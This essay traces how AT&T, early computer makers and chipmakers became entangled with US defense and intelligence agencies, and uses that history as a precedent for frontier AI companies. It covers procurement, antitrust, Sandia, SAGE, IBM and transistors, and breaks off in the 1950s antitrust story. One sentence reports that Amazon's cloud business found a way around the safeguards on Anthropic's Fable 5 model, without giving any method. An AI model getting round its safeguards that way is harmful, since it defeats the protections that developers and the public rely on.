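# National security ties of telephone, computer and chip companies as a precedent for AI

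## What it means for a company to be entangled with national security

The companies that built America's telephone network, first computers and first semiconductors all worked long and closely with the country's military and intelligence agencies, and companies that build artificial intelligence now work with them too. These relationships have rarely been simple. On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), parent of the Bell System of telephone companies, for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted the court to separate AT&T from its manufacturer, Western Electric, and to split Western Electric into three, according to the website History of Computer Communications. On May 13, President Harry Truman wrote to AT&T's president, urging the company to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Truman called the job "an opportunity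 to render an exceptional service in the national interest" in the letter, which Furman (1988) reproduces in *Contracting in the National Interest*. AT&T accepted in July and ran the laboratory for nearly 44 years, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *About Sandia*.

One part of the government wanted to dismantle AT&T while another wanted to rely on it. Entanglement is a lasting mutual dependence between a company and a state's security agencies, through money, secrets, legal duties or control. The most important part of this definition is that the dependence is mutual. A paper mill that sells to the Army is not entangled with it, since either side could find another partner within weeks. The nuclear weapons program, by contrast, needed an organization that could both do research and manage a factory, and officials chose AT&T's Bell System after looking at other firms. It is less clear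 what AT&T got in return. It took no profit or fee, and Furman, whose history Sandia itself published, thinks it had little to gain beyond the government's good will, though that was valuable to a company facing an antitrust suit.

Sometimes the state depends on companies more than they depend on it. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian institute oiip, uses "structural entanglement" to describe how the US government now carries out essential functions using the platforms, clouds and data of a few technology companies. Those companies also want things that only a state can provide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes policy submissions in which OpenAI and Anthropic asked federal agencies for classified intelligence about threats.

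A company and the government can be entangled even when they disagree. Anthropic's models were already running in classified government systems when the company and the Defense Department came into conflict in early 2026 over military uses of AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as a contest over who sets the limits. The dispute was serious because neither side could easily end the relationship.

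### Six mechanisms

Companies and security agencies become entangled in six main ways. In purchasing, or procurement, an agency buys a company's products, sometimes before any civilian would, and so pays for factories and experience as well as goods. In protection, defense officials shield a company from antitrust law because they want its work to continue. In secret cooperation, a company gives agencies access to its traffic, products or research on terms kept from the public. In a rescue, the government gives public money to an industry it fears losing to foreign rivals. Export control bars a company from sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreigners without a government license. In a takeover, the government takes charge of a company, as it did with the telephone network in 1918, or becomes an owner.

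Nationalization is full government ownership, and "soft nationalization" means growing government control that stops short of it. The Cairo Review describes a range of measures, from mild ones such as licenses for computing power and rules on priority access to formal seizure at the extreme.

These mechanisms can have opposite effects on a company. Purchasing and rescue bring it money, while export control takes away customers. They also reinforce one another. A company with important secret contracts has allies in government when it faces an antitrust suit, and a company with large government sales risks losing them if it refuses a request. Some recent measures combine mechanisms, such as the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, which is partly a rescue and partly a step toward ownership.

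### The agencies and the companies

The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, runs the armed forces and buys most of what they use. Since September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War, but this is a secondary title because only Congress can change the legal name (USAFacts, *Department of Defense or Department of War*). The department can also designate a supplier a supply chain risk. This is a government finding that the supplier endangers defense systems, and it can bar the supplier from defense work. The department applied this designation to Anthropic in March 2026, after the company prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Kris, 2026, *Non-State Entities and National Security*).

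The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department. By its own account (2016), it was established by a directive from President Truman in 1952. It collects the secrets of foreign adversaries, largely by intercepting their communications, and protects American national security systems from theft and damage. These two jobs conflict when an American company makes strong encryption, because a product that protects an American bank may also prevent the agency from reading a foreign ministry's communications. The NSA has recently taken on a role in AI as well. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported after conversations in Washington and San Francisco that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them.

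The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues most export licenses. The bureau says that relatively few of the exports it oversees need one. Whether an export does depends on the item's technical characteristics, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Under the rule on "deemed exports," which the bureau's *Policy Guidance* covers, passing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. This matters a good deal to laboratories with foreign researchers. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models by voluntary arrangement with their developers.

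The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces the laws against monopoly, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890. It sued AT&T in 1949 and again in 1974, when the Department of Justice (1974) described the company as the largest privately owned corporation in the world. Antitrust suits often end in a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The division's lawyers are responsible for protecting competition and do not run weapons programs, which helps explain how the government could sue a company and recruit it within a few months.

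Only a few companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google, which builds Gemini at its DeepMind unit; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Amazon and Microsoft also matter because other companies' models run in their data centers. In 2026, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the government then restricted access to the model for a time. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies may become regulators of a sort.

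### Classified, dual-use, and the numbers inside a model

By law, only people the government has cleared may see classified information. A company that takes on classified work needs cleared employees, secured rooms and separate computers, and it cannot tell its shareholders, or most of its own staff, what the work involves. This tends to make the company's relationship with the government last, because a rival would need time to get its own people and buildings cleared, and outsiders have trouble judging whether the public got good value.

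Dual-use technologies, such as telephone exchanges, processors and language models, have both civilian and military uses, whereas a torpedo has only a military one. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, calls AI the quintessential dual-use technology. Civilian sales can pay for much of the development of such products, but restrictions meant for foreign armies also affect ordinary customers.

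Model weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that are adjusted during training until an AI model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the trained model. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access. Other developers publish theirs, making the models "open-weight". A thief can copy weights far more easily than a chip factory, and a developer who has published them cannot take them back.

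### Four questions for a precedent

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) proposes as a historical law that every dual-use technology that materially changes the power of states has come under government authority in its national security uses, whoever invented it. Its example is telecommunications, where private companies built the networks, regulation followed, and governments then required access for security purposes. That is a fair outline of what happened to telephones, but "government authority" here covers everything from a wiretap order to outright seizure, which affect a company very differently. Four narrower questions are more useful than one law for all these technologies.

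An agency that supplies most of a company's income can set terms by threatening to withdraw it. Kris observes that traditional defense contractors earn their money mainly from the US government and approved foreign militaries, so they have strong reasons to go along with official wishes. Bowne writes that commercial industry funds most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, whereas national security needs and federal money drove earlier military technologies. The contrast is not perfect, since Bell's revenue came from telephone subscribers, and Kris himself mentions Teflon, a DuPont invention that was later used in the Apollo program. An agency that supplies only a modest share of a company's revenue may also have more influence than that share suggests. The AI firms that Bowne surveyed regarded the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

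One aspect of entanglement is who owns the knowledge, which may sit in patents, classified files, engineers' heads or model weights. A government can get at some of these more easily than others. A court can order a company to license its patents. A government that seized a model's weights would have a working model at once, but it would still need the researchers to build the next one, and they can quit. Kris argues that technology, data and talent have shifted toward private organizations since the late twentieth century. In April 2026 he still thought states were probably ahead in cryptography, but that exception looks weaker since OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

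How entangled a company is with national security depends partly on whether it and the government can each turn to someone else. The government can choose among several frontier developers, and Chinese developers give away capable open-weight models that, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out, even contractors inside US defense supply chains can obtain. For a company, the alternative is another customer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet have so many civilian and foreign customers that, in Kris's view, they are in a position to defy a government. The number of suppliers can overstate the government's freedom to choose, because once an agency has built its systems around one company's cloud or model, switching is slow and expensive. Kris suggests that agencies design major programs for several vendors from the start, though he concedes that this might make them less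 efficient.

A company's ability to refuse the government depends partly on the law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders first and direct some private production, and in 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make developers of powerful AI models share safety-test results with the government. Regulation can also limit a company's choices. Kris notes that AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and that companies in its position often had little choice but to comply in a war or crisis. Today's technology companies refuse more often. Google declined in 2018 to continue helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, though it later changed its position, and Musk limited the use of his Starlink satellite service in the Ukraine war.

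Kris also thinks companies refuse because they now supply running services, where they once delivered finished products. A rifle maker has no say in how its rifles are used after delivery, but a company whose model answers each military query on a live system is more closely involved in what the customer does with it, and finds it harder to disclaim responsibility. In China, by contrast, the government can steer private firms through data rules, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize one, as The Cairo Review argues.

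A precedent can match AI on one of these questions and fail on another. The Bell System was privately funded, as AI companies are, but it was a monopoly. Early chipmakers had competitors, as AI companies do, but they depended on military orders more than any frontier AI company does today. A general resemblance therefore proves little unless AI also matches the precedent on the point that made the mechanism work. If military purchasing shaped the chip industry because the military was at first almost the only buyer, then whether the lesson applies to AI depends on who pays, and it hardly matters that chips and AI models are both dual-use. Takeover depends on legal power, so a government can attempt it even with a company that has never sold it anything, though whether the company would still be worth having afterwards depends on who holds the knowledge.

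### Chronology, 1918 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1918–1919 | The federal government controls the telephone and telegraph networks for a year. |
| January 1949 | The Justice Department sues AT&T and Western Electric. |
| July 1949 | AT&T agrees to run Sandia. |
| 1950 | Congress passes the Defense Production Act. |
| November 1952 | Truman establishes the NSA. |
| 1956 | A consent decree ends the 1949 suit. |
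| November 1974 | The Justice Department sues AT&T a second time. |
| 1975 | Senate investigators reveal that telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international messages. |
| January 1982 | AT&T agrees to give up its local telephone companies; the breakup takes effect in 1984. |
| 1987 | American chipmakers found SEMATECH, a research consortium, and Congress agrees to help fund it. |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. |
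| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI invokes the Defense Production Act. |
| July 2025 | The Defense Department announces contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after one with OpenAI. |
| August 2025 | The government takes a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. |
| March 2026 | The Defense Department designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. |
| June 2026 | President Donald Trump orders a voluntary scheme for government access to frontier models before release; the government temporarily restricts Anthropic's Fable 5. |
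| December 2026 | VandeHei reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause mathematical work that could help to break encryption. |

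## The military as first customer for computers and chips

The US military paid for the first American electronic computers when hardly any business wanted one, and in the early 1960s the government bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits. Both industries later outgrew these early customers. Purchasing is more likely than the other mechanisms to have created new industries, but the case is stronger for some products than for others, and much depended on how the military bought.

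### The first computers

In 1943 the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory hired the University of Pennsylvania to build the ENIAC, an electronic machine that could calculate firing tables for artillery. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed it. Several leading figures in government science opposed the project. Samuel Caldwell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought electronic equipment too unreliable for computation, and George Stibitz of Bell Labs recommended relays, the electromechanical switches used in telephone exchanges. The Army went ahead anyway. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of the book *Creating the Computer*, the finished machine had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled 1,800 square feet and cost almost $800,000. It was ready only after the Second World War ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to the National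 Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999).

The Army did little to keep the technology to itself. The mathematician John von Neumann's report on the EDVAC, ENIAC's planned successor, set out the stored-program design, in which a computer holds its instructions in memory and can change them as easily as data. The report circulated so widely that Army patent lawyers ruled its ideas to be in the public domain. Von Neumann then built a computer at Princeton with Army and Navy money, and laboratories elsewhere copied it from his drawings. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, attributes this openness to a belief within the armed forces that they would need a substantial industry and research base to make use of computers. British codebreakers had Colossus, an electronic machine roughly comparable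 to ENIAC, two years earlier, and they had ten of an improved version by the end of the war. But Britain kept the details secret until the mid-1970s, so British companies could not openly build on them.

The US Navy's codebreakers were secretive too, but they kept their engineers together in a private company. As the war ended, these engineers turned down civil service jobs, and National Cash Register, which had housed their machine-building laboratory, wanted to return to making office equipment. Two reserve officers proposed a new firm to serve the Navy's computing needs. *Military Roots* recounts that the founders and their backers approached seventeen companies, all of which declined to invest. An investor with Navy connections finally came forward, and Engineering Research Associates (ERA) opened in St. Paul, Minnesota, in 1946. The firm was too new to be legally eligible for large government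 contracts, so the Navy bent the rules and gave noncompetitive contracts to ERA and to an established sister firm in the same building. Forty of ERA's 51 founding technical staff came from the Navy's codebreaking unit in Washington.

In 1947 the Navy ordered a general-purpose computer from ERA, hoping that one programmable machine could replace many single-purpose ones. ERA delivered it in December 1950 and a year later got permission to sell a commercial version. By one estimate, ERA accounted for 80 percent of the dollar value of computers sold in the United States through 1952. But it had little idea how to sell to commercial customers. The commercial version came with no documentation or operating system, and ERA built only one. Remington Rand, a maker of office machines, bought the company in 1952.

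Eckert and Mauchly looked for commercial customers from the start and nearly went broke. They spent $278,000 on a computer for the aircraft company Northrop, which had agreed to pay $100,000. Their firm also failed a security clearance in 1948 and lost several government orders before officials cleared it. In early 1950 they too sold their company to Remington Rand. The Census Bureau received their UNIVAC in 1951. The machine eventually sold 46 units and made Remington Rand the market leader for a few years. Military orders could evidently keep a computer company alive through the late 1940s, but it did not learn from them how to deal with businesses.

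A civilian agency might have taken on the military's role. The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, chose suppliers for other agencies and tended to favor small firms such as ERA and Eckert and Mauchly's. In 1950 its own engineers completed the SEAC, the first stored-program computer in regular use in the country, for an estimated $188,000. In 1953 the bureau got into a political fight over a battery additive it had tested and found worthless. The new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, complained that it had ignored "the play of the marketplace" and moved its military-funded work to the armed forces' own laboratories. The bureau's computer program never recovered. *Military Roots* describes the outcome as part of a lasting American settlement in which the government could pay for applied technology only if it had a noneconomic purpose, such as health or national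 security.

### Whirlwind and SAGE

Whirlwind, the most expensive of the early projects, was in trouble until the Air Force found a use for it. MIT began it in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator for training pilots and testing aircraft designs. Jay Forrester, the graduate student who led the work, planned on two years and $875,000. He soon decided that analog machinery, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as the rotation of a shaft, would respond too slowly to a pilot, and switched to a digital computer. According to the National Research Council, his estimate for the computer alone rose to $1.9 million in March 1946 and almost $3 million by 1947.

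In 1948 Whirlwind passed to the mathematics branch of the Office of Naval Research, which was then paying for most of the computer projects in the country. MIT requested almost $1.5 million for fiscal 1949, about 80 percent of the office's mathematics budget. The office granted $1.2 million, and $750,000 the following year. In 1950 a review panel concluded that Whirlwind lacked a suitable mission, since by then almost everyone had forgotten the flight simulator. The Navy planned to spend only $250,000 on it in 1951.

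The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the United States had few means of stopping a bomber that might carry one. George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defense, realized that a computer fast enough to simulate an aircraft in flight might also be able to track real ones by radar. He persuaded the Air Force to help pay for MIT's Whirlwind computer. In fiscal 1951, the Air Force supplied about $600,000 of the roughly $900,000 that MIT spent on the project. In all, the Navy spent roughly $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million.

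It led to the air defense system called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Each of its 23 command centers took in data from more than 100 sources, mostly radars, and displayed the aircraft on screens for operators to identify. IBM supplied two computers to each center, one as a backup. The first center opened in 1958 and the last in 1963. By then military planners were more worried about missiles than bombers, and SAGE was already out of date. The National Research Council puts its total cost at $8 billion to $12 billion.

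The computer industry got more lasting value from SAGE than the Air Force did. To make Whirlwind fast and reliable, Forrester had developed magnetic core memory, which stores each binary digit in the magnetization of a tiny ring. It remained the dominant form of computer memory until the early 1970s and earned MIT $25 million in royalties from nongovernment sales. The System Development Corporation, a nonprofit that split off from the RAND Corporation to write SAGE's software, had trained more than 10,000 people in computer systems by 1963, and about 6,000 of them had left for other employers. The company did not mind the departures because it regarded itself partly as a university for programmers, and it chose not to match outside salary offers. IBM also drew on its SAGE work when it built the SABRE airline reservation system with American Airlines.

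### IBM and the Defense Calculator

In the late 1940s IBM dominated the American market for punched-card office machines, which sorted and tabulated records. Its managers saw no commercial market for computers, but the Korean War helped change their minds. In 1950 Thomas Watson Sr., who ran the company, pledged its resources to the war effort, and IBM staff surveyed the government's computing needs. His son, Thomas Watson Jr., used the results to persuade him that there was demand for about twenty machines.

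IBM first called its 701 computer the Defense Calculator. The company paid for the development itself, partly because it had been assured that the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each take at least one. It built nineteen and rented them for $20,000 a month, when its other machines rented for around $300. Nearly all went to military installations and defense contractors. A government body, the National Production Authority, decided the order in which customers received them (Haigh, 2009, *Computing the American Way*).

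The prospect of government orders had thus led IBM to spend its own money, without a research contract. It also helped win approval for the 650, a smaller machine for businesses. IBM forecast sales of 250, and its Washington office promised to sell 50 of them to the government. IBM eventually sold 1,800.

The weapons laboratories ordered computers much more powerful than businesses needed. In 1955 Livermore commissioned the Livermore Automatic Research Computer (LARC) from Remington Rand, and it required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. IBM built the Stretch supercomputer for Los Alamos between 1956 and 1961 and then made seven more. About half of the Stretch machines it sold went to nuclear weapons work. Mowery reports that federal installations were at most 10 percent of all American computers by 1966, but in 1972 the government still accounted for more than 40 percent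 of sales in the highest-performance class.

The National Research Council estimates that the government funded roughly three-quarters of the computing field before 1960. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development during the 1950s and for about 35 percent as late as 1963. For computer hardware makers overall, Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* puts the federal share of research and development at perhaps 60 percent in the 1950s, about a third by the mid-1960s, 13 percent in 1980 and 0.4 percent in 1997.

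IBM similarly depended on military contracts in the 1950s. According to Haigh, it took in $792 million over the decade from SAGE and other military computer contracts, and $705 million from its general-purpose computers. From 1952 to 1955, SAGE alone accounted for 80 percent of IBM's revenue from stored-program computers. That share may overstate SAGE's importance, because the Air Force paid up front while other customers paid rent over several years. But the $705 million from general-purpose computers also includes some defense money, paid as rent on the 701s.

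These contracts helped IBM greatly, but they do not fully explain why it dominated the industry. About eighty organizations made computers in the United States during the 1950s, and for most of them the first customer was the military or a defense contractor. But IBM also had a sales force that already called on large offices, and factories with long experience of making printers and card readers. Many of the small firms did good technical work and then became part of larger ones, as ERA had. By the mid-1950s IBM had most of the American market, and in the 1960s people joked about IBM and the Seven Dwarfs. The Justice Department began an antitrust investigation of IBM in 1952, although, as Haigh points out, the government had done more than any other customer to create IBM's monopoly.

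### The transistor and the fear of secrecy

Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs made the first transistor, a small solid device that can do the work of a vacuum tube, in late 1947. AT&T wanted it for the telephone network, and the military had not directly funded the work. Managers at Bell Labs still worried that the armed forces would classify the transistor and prevent its civilian use. In June 1948 they demonstrated it privately to senior military researchers, partly to find out whether they would. William Shockley, who led the group, also worried that a rival team at Purdue University had already made the same discovery and had it classified, so he asked an official of the Army Signal Corps, which was paying for the Purdue work. The Purdue team had not made the discovery, and the military did not ask Bell Labs to keep the transistor secret.

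The military helped spread transistor technology. In September 1951 Bell Labs held a five-day symposium, for which the armed services nominated guests from their own ranks and from their contractors, according to Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951). Mowery counts 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. The military then distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. A second symposium, in 1952, taught production methods to companies that had paid a $25,000 license fee. Much of what they learned went out of date because a better design soon replaced the early type of transistor it covered.

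AT&T had its own reasons to be generous. The 1949 antitrust suit was still pending, and high prices for transistors or patents would have drawn attention to its market power. McMahon, who attended the symposium described in *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951* (1990), thought that a nationwide transistor industry was in the interest of both the military and the Bell System.

Companies still had to learn to make transistors in quantity, which took much trial and error. By 1953 the Defense Department was paying for pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA. Defense money also helped build a large Western Electric transistor plant in Pennsylvania. At first, research made up only a small part of the government's development contracts with semiconductor firms, because officials cared more about getting even primitive transistors into production. By 1952 Western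 Electric and a few other firms had made about 90,000 of the early type and sold them mainly to the military, according to History of Computer Communications. Mowery suggests that spending on this scale convinced companies that the government was serious and encouraged them to invest too.

### Research contracts and orders for goods

Federal research contracts and federal orders went to different kinds of firm. An agency can't inspect the results of research in advance, so it has good reason to choose a company it already knows. When it orders parts, it can test what it gets. In 1959 newer semiconductor firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received only 22 percent of the industry's federal research and development contracts but made 63 percent of its sales. These figures, which Mowery takes from the economist John Tilton, suggest that officials were not very good at choosing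 the firms that would succeed when they funded research.

The military was willing to buy from companies with little or no record of supplying it. Texas Instruments produced a silicon transistor in 1954, and the armed forces quickly adopted it for radar and missiles. The figures do not quite show that military orders made the newer firms successful, since the 63 percent includes civilian sales, but Mowery concludes that purchasing was at least as important as research funding in shaping the industry.

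Jack Kilby invented the integrated circuit, which combines several transistors on one piece of silicon, at Texas Instruments in 1958 with little military funding. The company hoped for a product that would expand the military market and, in time, the commercial one. Mowery compares the prospect of large military contracts to a prize, because it led the company to risk its own money on something that would meet military requirements. Noyce, a manager at the rival firm Fairchild, took a similar view of the whole industry. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he credited direct military subsidy with some of the new technology and company-sponsored research with much more.

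The Air Force and NASA were among the first customers for microchips, which they used for missiles and for guidance in space, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). The table uses Mowery's figures for total US sales and the government's share, which are multiplied to give the last two columns.

| Year | US sales of integrated circuits ($ millions) | Government share | Government purchases ($ millions) | All other purchases ($ millions) |
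|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 | 36 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 | 264 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 | 963 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 | 1,872 |

The government's share of integrated circuit purchases fell by nine-tenths between 1962 and 1978, but its spending on them grew about fiftyfold. Computer makers were already buying 35 percent of integrated circuits in 1965, and makers of industrial and consumer products bought a growing share after that.

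### How early orders brought down costs

The military had already bought so many circuits that prices fell, which helped attract civilian customers. Tilton estimated that the production cost of these early devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the total number made doubled, a relationship called a learning curve.

The savings compound, so if each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a device by a fraction r, n doublings multiply that cost by (1 − r)ⁿ. Suppose a company has made 1,000 circuits and can now make them for $100 each. After five doublings, when it has made 32,000, each circuit costs about $33 (0.8⁵ × $100) if every doubling saves 20 percent, or about $17 (0.7⁵ × $100) if every doubling saves 30 percent.

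The early doublings are also the easiest to reach. This company needs to make only 1,000 more circuits for its first doubling, but 16,000 more for its fifth. A customer who will pay high prices for a few thousand circuits can therefore do a lot to lower the price for later customers. Missile designers were such customers because they needed small, light electronics and could pay more than makers of office machines.

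A customer that starts buying later lowers a company's costs much less than an early one does. If a buyer has taken 10 percent of everything a company ever made, the company's costs would be only about 3 to 6 percent higher without those orders. Most governments started buying AI models after commercial customers had arrived, so their position is closer to this buyer's than to the Pentagon's in 1962.

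The calculation probably overstates the effect of military orders, since it attributes the whole fall in costs to experience. Some of the decline must have come from scientific advances that did not depend on how many circuits a company had sold.

### Second sources

The military was wary of relying on a single supplier. If engineers designed a missile around one company's circuit, and that company had production problems or went out of business, the program could be delayed. The armed forces therefore required a "second source", another American company that could make an electronically and functionally identical part.

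To meet this requirement, a company had to give a competitor its design and enough knowledge of its manufacturing process to produce a true copy. The company gave up some of its advantage in return for the military's orders. The armed forces got a safer supply, and other firms gained access to the company's techniques. Broad licensing of AT&T's patents under the 1956 consent decree also made technology available to other firms.

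As a result, new companies could enter the industry, and they often did best. Employees of established electronics firms founded many of them, and others, such as Texas Instruments, came from different lines of business. Large firms still did much of the research, but newer ones were more successful at making and selling new devices, especially once the integrated circuit arrived. Mowery argues that this helped while nobody knew which technical approach would work, because many firms tried different ones and competition quickly eliminated the failures.

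Military money strengthened IBM, which already dominated office machines, but in the chip industry it helped newcomers overtake established firms. The products probably explain part of the difference. Engineers could test a chip against a specification, so they did not much care who had made it. A business that rented a computer needed software, repairs and advice for years, and IBM could provide these better than a new firm could.

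### Did the military create these markets?

Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* attributes the birth and "explosive growth" of integrated circuits directly to a combination of factors, beginning with wise Defense Department policy. The evidence for the military's role is much stronger for the growth than for the birth. Bell Labs invented the transistor for telephones, and Texas Instruments paid for most of Kilby's work. Texas Instruments also had civilian customers in mind from the start, and one of its first demonstrations of the integrated circuit was a small computer.

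Transistors also had some early commercial buyers. Until 1954 the only consumer products to use them were a few hearing aids, according to Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*. Customers accepted the high price because they saved on batteries, which were expensive for hearing aids with vacuum tubes. Texas Instruments then looked for a mass market, and the first all-transistor radio appeared that year. Manufacturers sold 1.3 million transistors in 1954, and annual sales had reached about 850 million by 1966, according to Invention & Technology. Transistors would probably have become a large civilian business without military orders, though perhaps more slowly. The argument that military orders were necessary is stronger for integrated circuits, because the government was their only buyer in 1962.

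Federal research money was also only one element in the success of the computer companies that used it, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). The companies still had to spend heavily on their own development, factories and marketing.

Several European companies bought transistor licenses from AT&T in 1952, including Philips, Siemens, Telefunken, Pye and English Electric, according to EEJournal. A lack of access to Bell's patents therefore cannot explain why European chipmakers fell behind. Mowery, drawing on work by the economist Franco Malerba, points to differences in government policy. American support for semiconductor research was much larger, especially in the 1950s. Britain was also cutting back its missile and space programs in the late 1950s and early 1960s, while the United States was expanding its own.

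European governments spent their money differently too. In Britain and on the continent, more of it went to government and university laboratories, and contracts paid for research more than for development, so most projects had little connection with commercial products. Defense ministries in Western Europe also gave most of their research funding and orders to established suppliers. These differences support the idea that American purchasing mattered, but they cannot prove it, because the United States also had a larger domestic market and different antitrust policies.

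Japan built a chip industry without a military customer on anything like the American scale. Large electronics companies that made both components and finished products dominated the industry, and by the 1980s they were competing intensely with American chipmakers. Defense orders gave the United States an early lead, but another country could catch up without them.

### When the military became a minor customer

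The Pentagon's influence declined along with its share of the market, as its experience with programming languages shows. In 1959 it brought together experts from government, universities and industry to define COBOL, a common language for business programs, and it then required the general-purpose computers it bought to support the language. Manufacturers complied because the Defense Department was such a large customer for custom software, and COBOL spread widely in civilian business. In the 1980s the department tried something similar with Ada, a language it wanted for all defense software and hoped commercial developers would use too. They largely ignored it because defense work was no longer a big enough part of their business. Converting the department's existing software to Ada would also have been very difficult.

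Much the same happened with chips. By the 1970s, circuits built to military specifications were often less advanced than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration. Commercial firms were bringing out new products quickly, while military purchasing had become slow. In 1980 the Defense Department began a program to close the gap, planning to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years on very fast circuits for weapons. It lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and, according to Mowery, failed to meet its objectives.

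## How defense work protected the Bell telephone monopoly, and when it stopped doing so

Unlike the early computer and chip makers, AT&T never depended on military orders. But defense officials relied on its laboratories, factories and network, and they twice tried to save the company from a breakup. In 1956 AT&T kept all its businesses. In 1982 it agreed to give up its local telephone companies, although the secretary of defense had urged the Justice Department to drop the case.

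### The Bell System and its defense work

AT&T was a holding company. Its operating companies connected homes and offices, its Long Lines department carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. In 1956 the Bell system owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which gave it more than 90 percent of the national market and left rival manufacturers with very few potential buyers, even for a better telephone or exchange.

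The armed forces valued this same combination of research, manufacturing and operations. During the Second World War, Bell Labs took on about a thousand military projects, including radar, tank radios and machines for encrypting messages. After the war, Bell Labs and Western Electric developed the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles, which guarded American cities from 1954. By 1950, Bell Labs had about 6,000 employees, a third of them scientists and engineers.

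AT&T took over Sandia because the University of California no longer wanted to run it. The university had managed Sandia as a branch of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, but its regents thought a university should not work on ordnance in peacetime. Mervin Kelly of AT&T's Bell Labs studied the problem for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. His study supported a move to industrial management, and the commission then chose AT&T.

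AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, was worried about the pending antitrust suit. On May 30 he asked the commission how the government could want AT&T for this job while trying to break up the combination that qualified it. A week later the head of the Antitrust Division agreed that antitrust law was no obstacle to the contract. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, also raised the matter with President Truman. Wilson later wrote that Lilienthal had hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the suit.

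This is weak evidence of a bargain because it is one man's impression of what another implied. Furman points out that the government later refused AT&T's request to postpone the case, although in practice little happened until 1951.

The contract itself was unusually generous in some ways and strict in others:

- **Fee and costs.** The government paid no profit or fee but reimbursed all costs, except where senior officers had acted in bad faith or with willful misconduct.
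- **Liability.** The government accepted responsibility for injuries and damage to outsiders, even if the contractor's own negligence had caused them.
- **Inventions.** The commission decided whether to patent what Sandia's employees invented and who would own the rights. AT&T received a nonexclusive license to the government's patents from Sandia.
- **Sales.** Until 1983 AT&T could sell Sandia nothing except communications equipment.

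General James McCormack, who oversaw weapons work at the commission, had wanted to pay AT&T a fee so that the commission could make the company pay for its blunders. AT&T refused the fee. Wilson was afraid that the public would accuse the company of profiting from weapons, as it had accused the chemical company DuPont after the First World War. AT&T also wanted to avoid detailed rules on costs, and under the final contract it only had to follow "good industrial practice." Sandia became a subsidiary of Western Electric with $1,000 in capital, which it invested in savings bonds. The government owned Sandia's buildings and furniture.

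The contract strengthened AT&T's defense in the antitrust suit. In his letter accepting the work, Wilson wrote that Western Electric and Bell Labs were effective because they belonged to one system. Defense officials said much the same for the next thirty years.

### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

Besides the breakup of Western Electric, the Justice Department asked the court to make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone at reasonable royalties. According to the complaint, Bell had refused licenses to competitors and threatened others with patent suits.

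In early 1952, AT&T got the suit frozen with the Defense Department's support, on the ground that the Korean War effort needed Bell. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the company began to lobby for outright dismissal.

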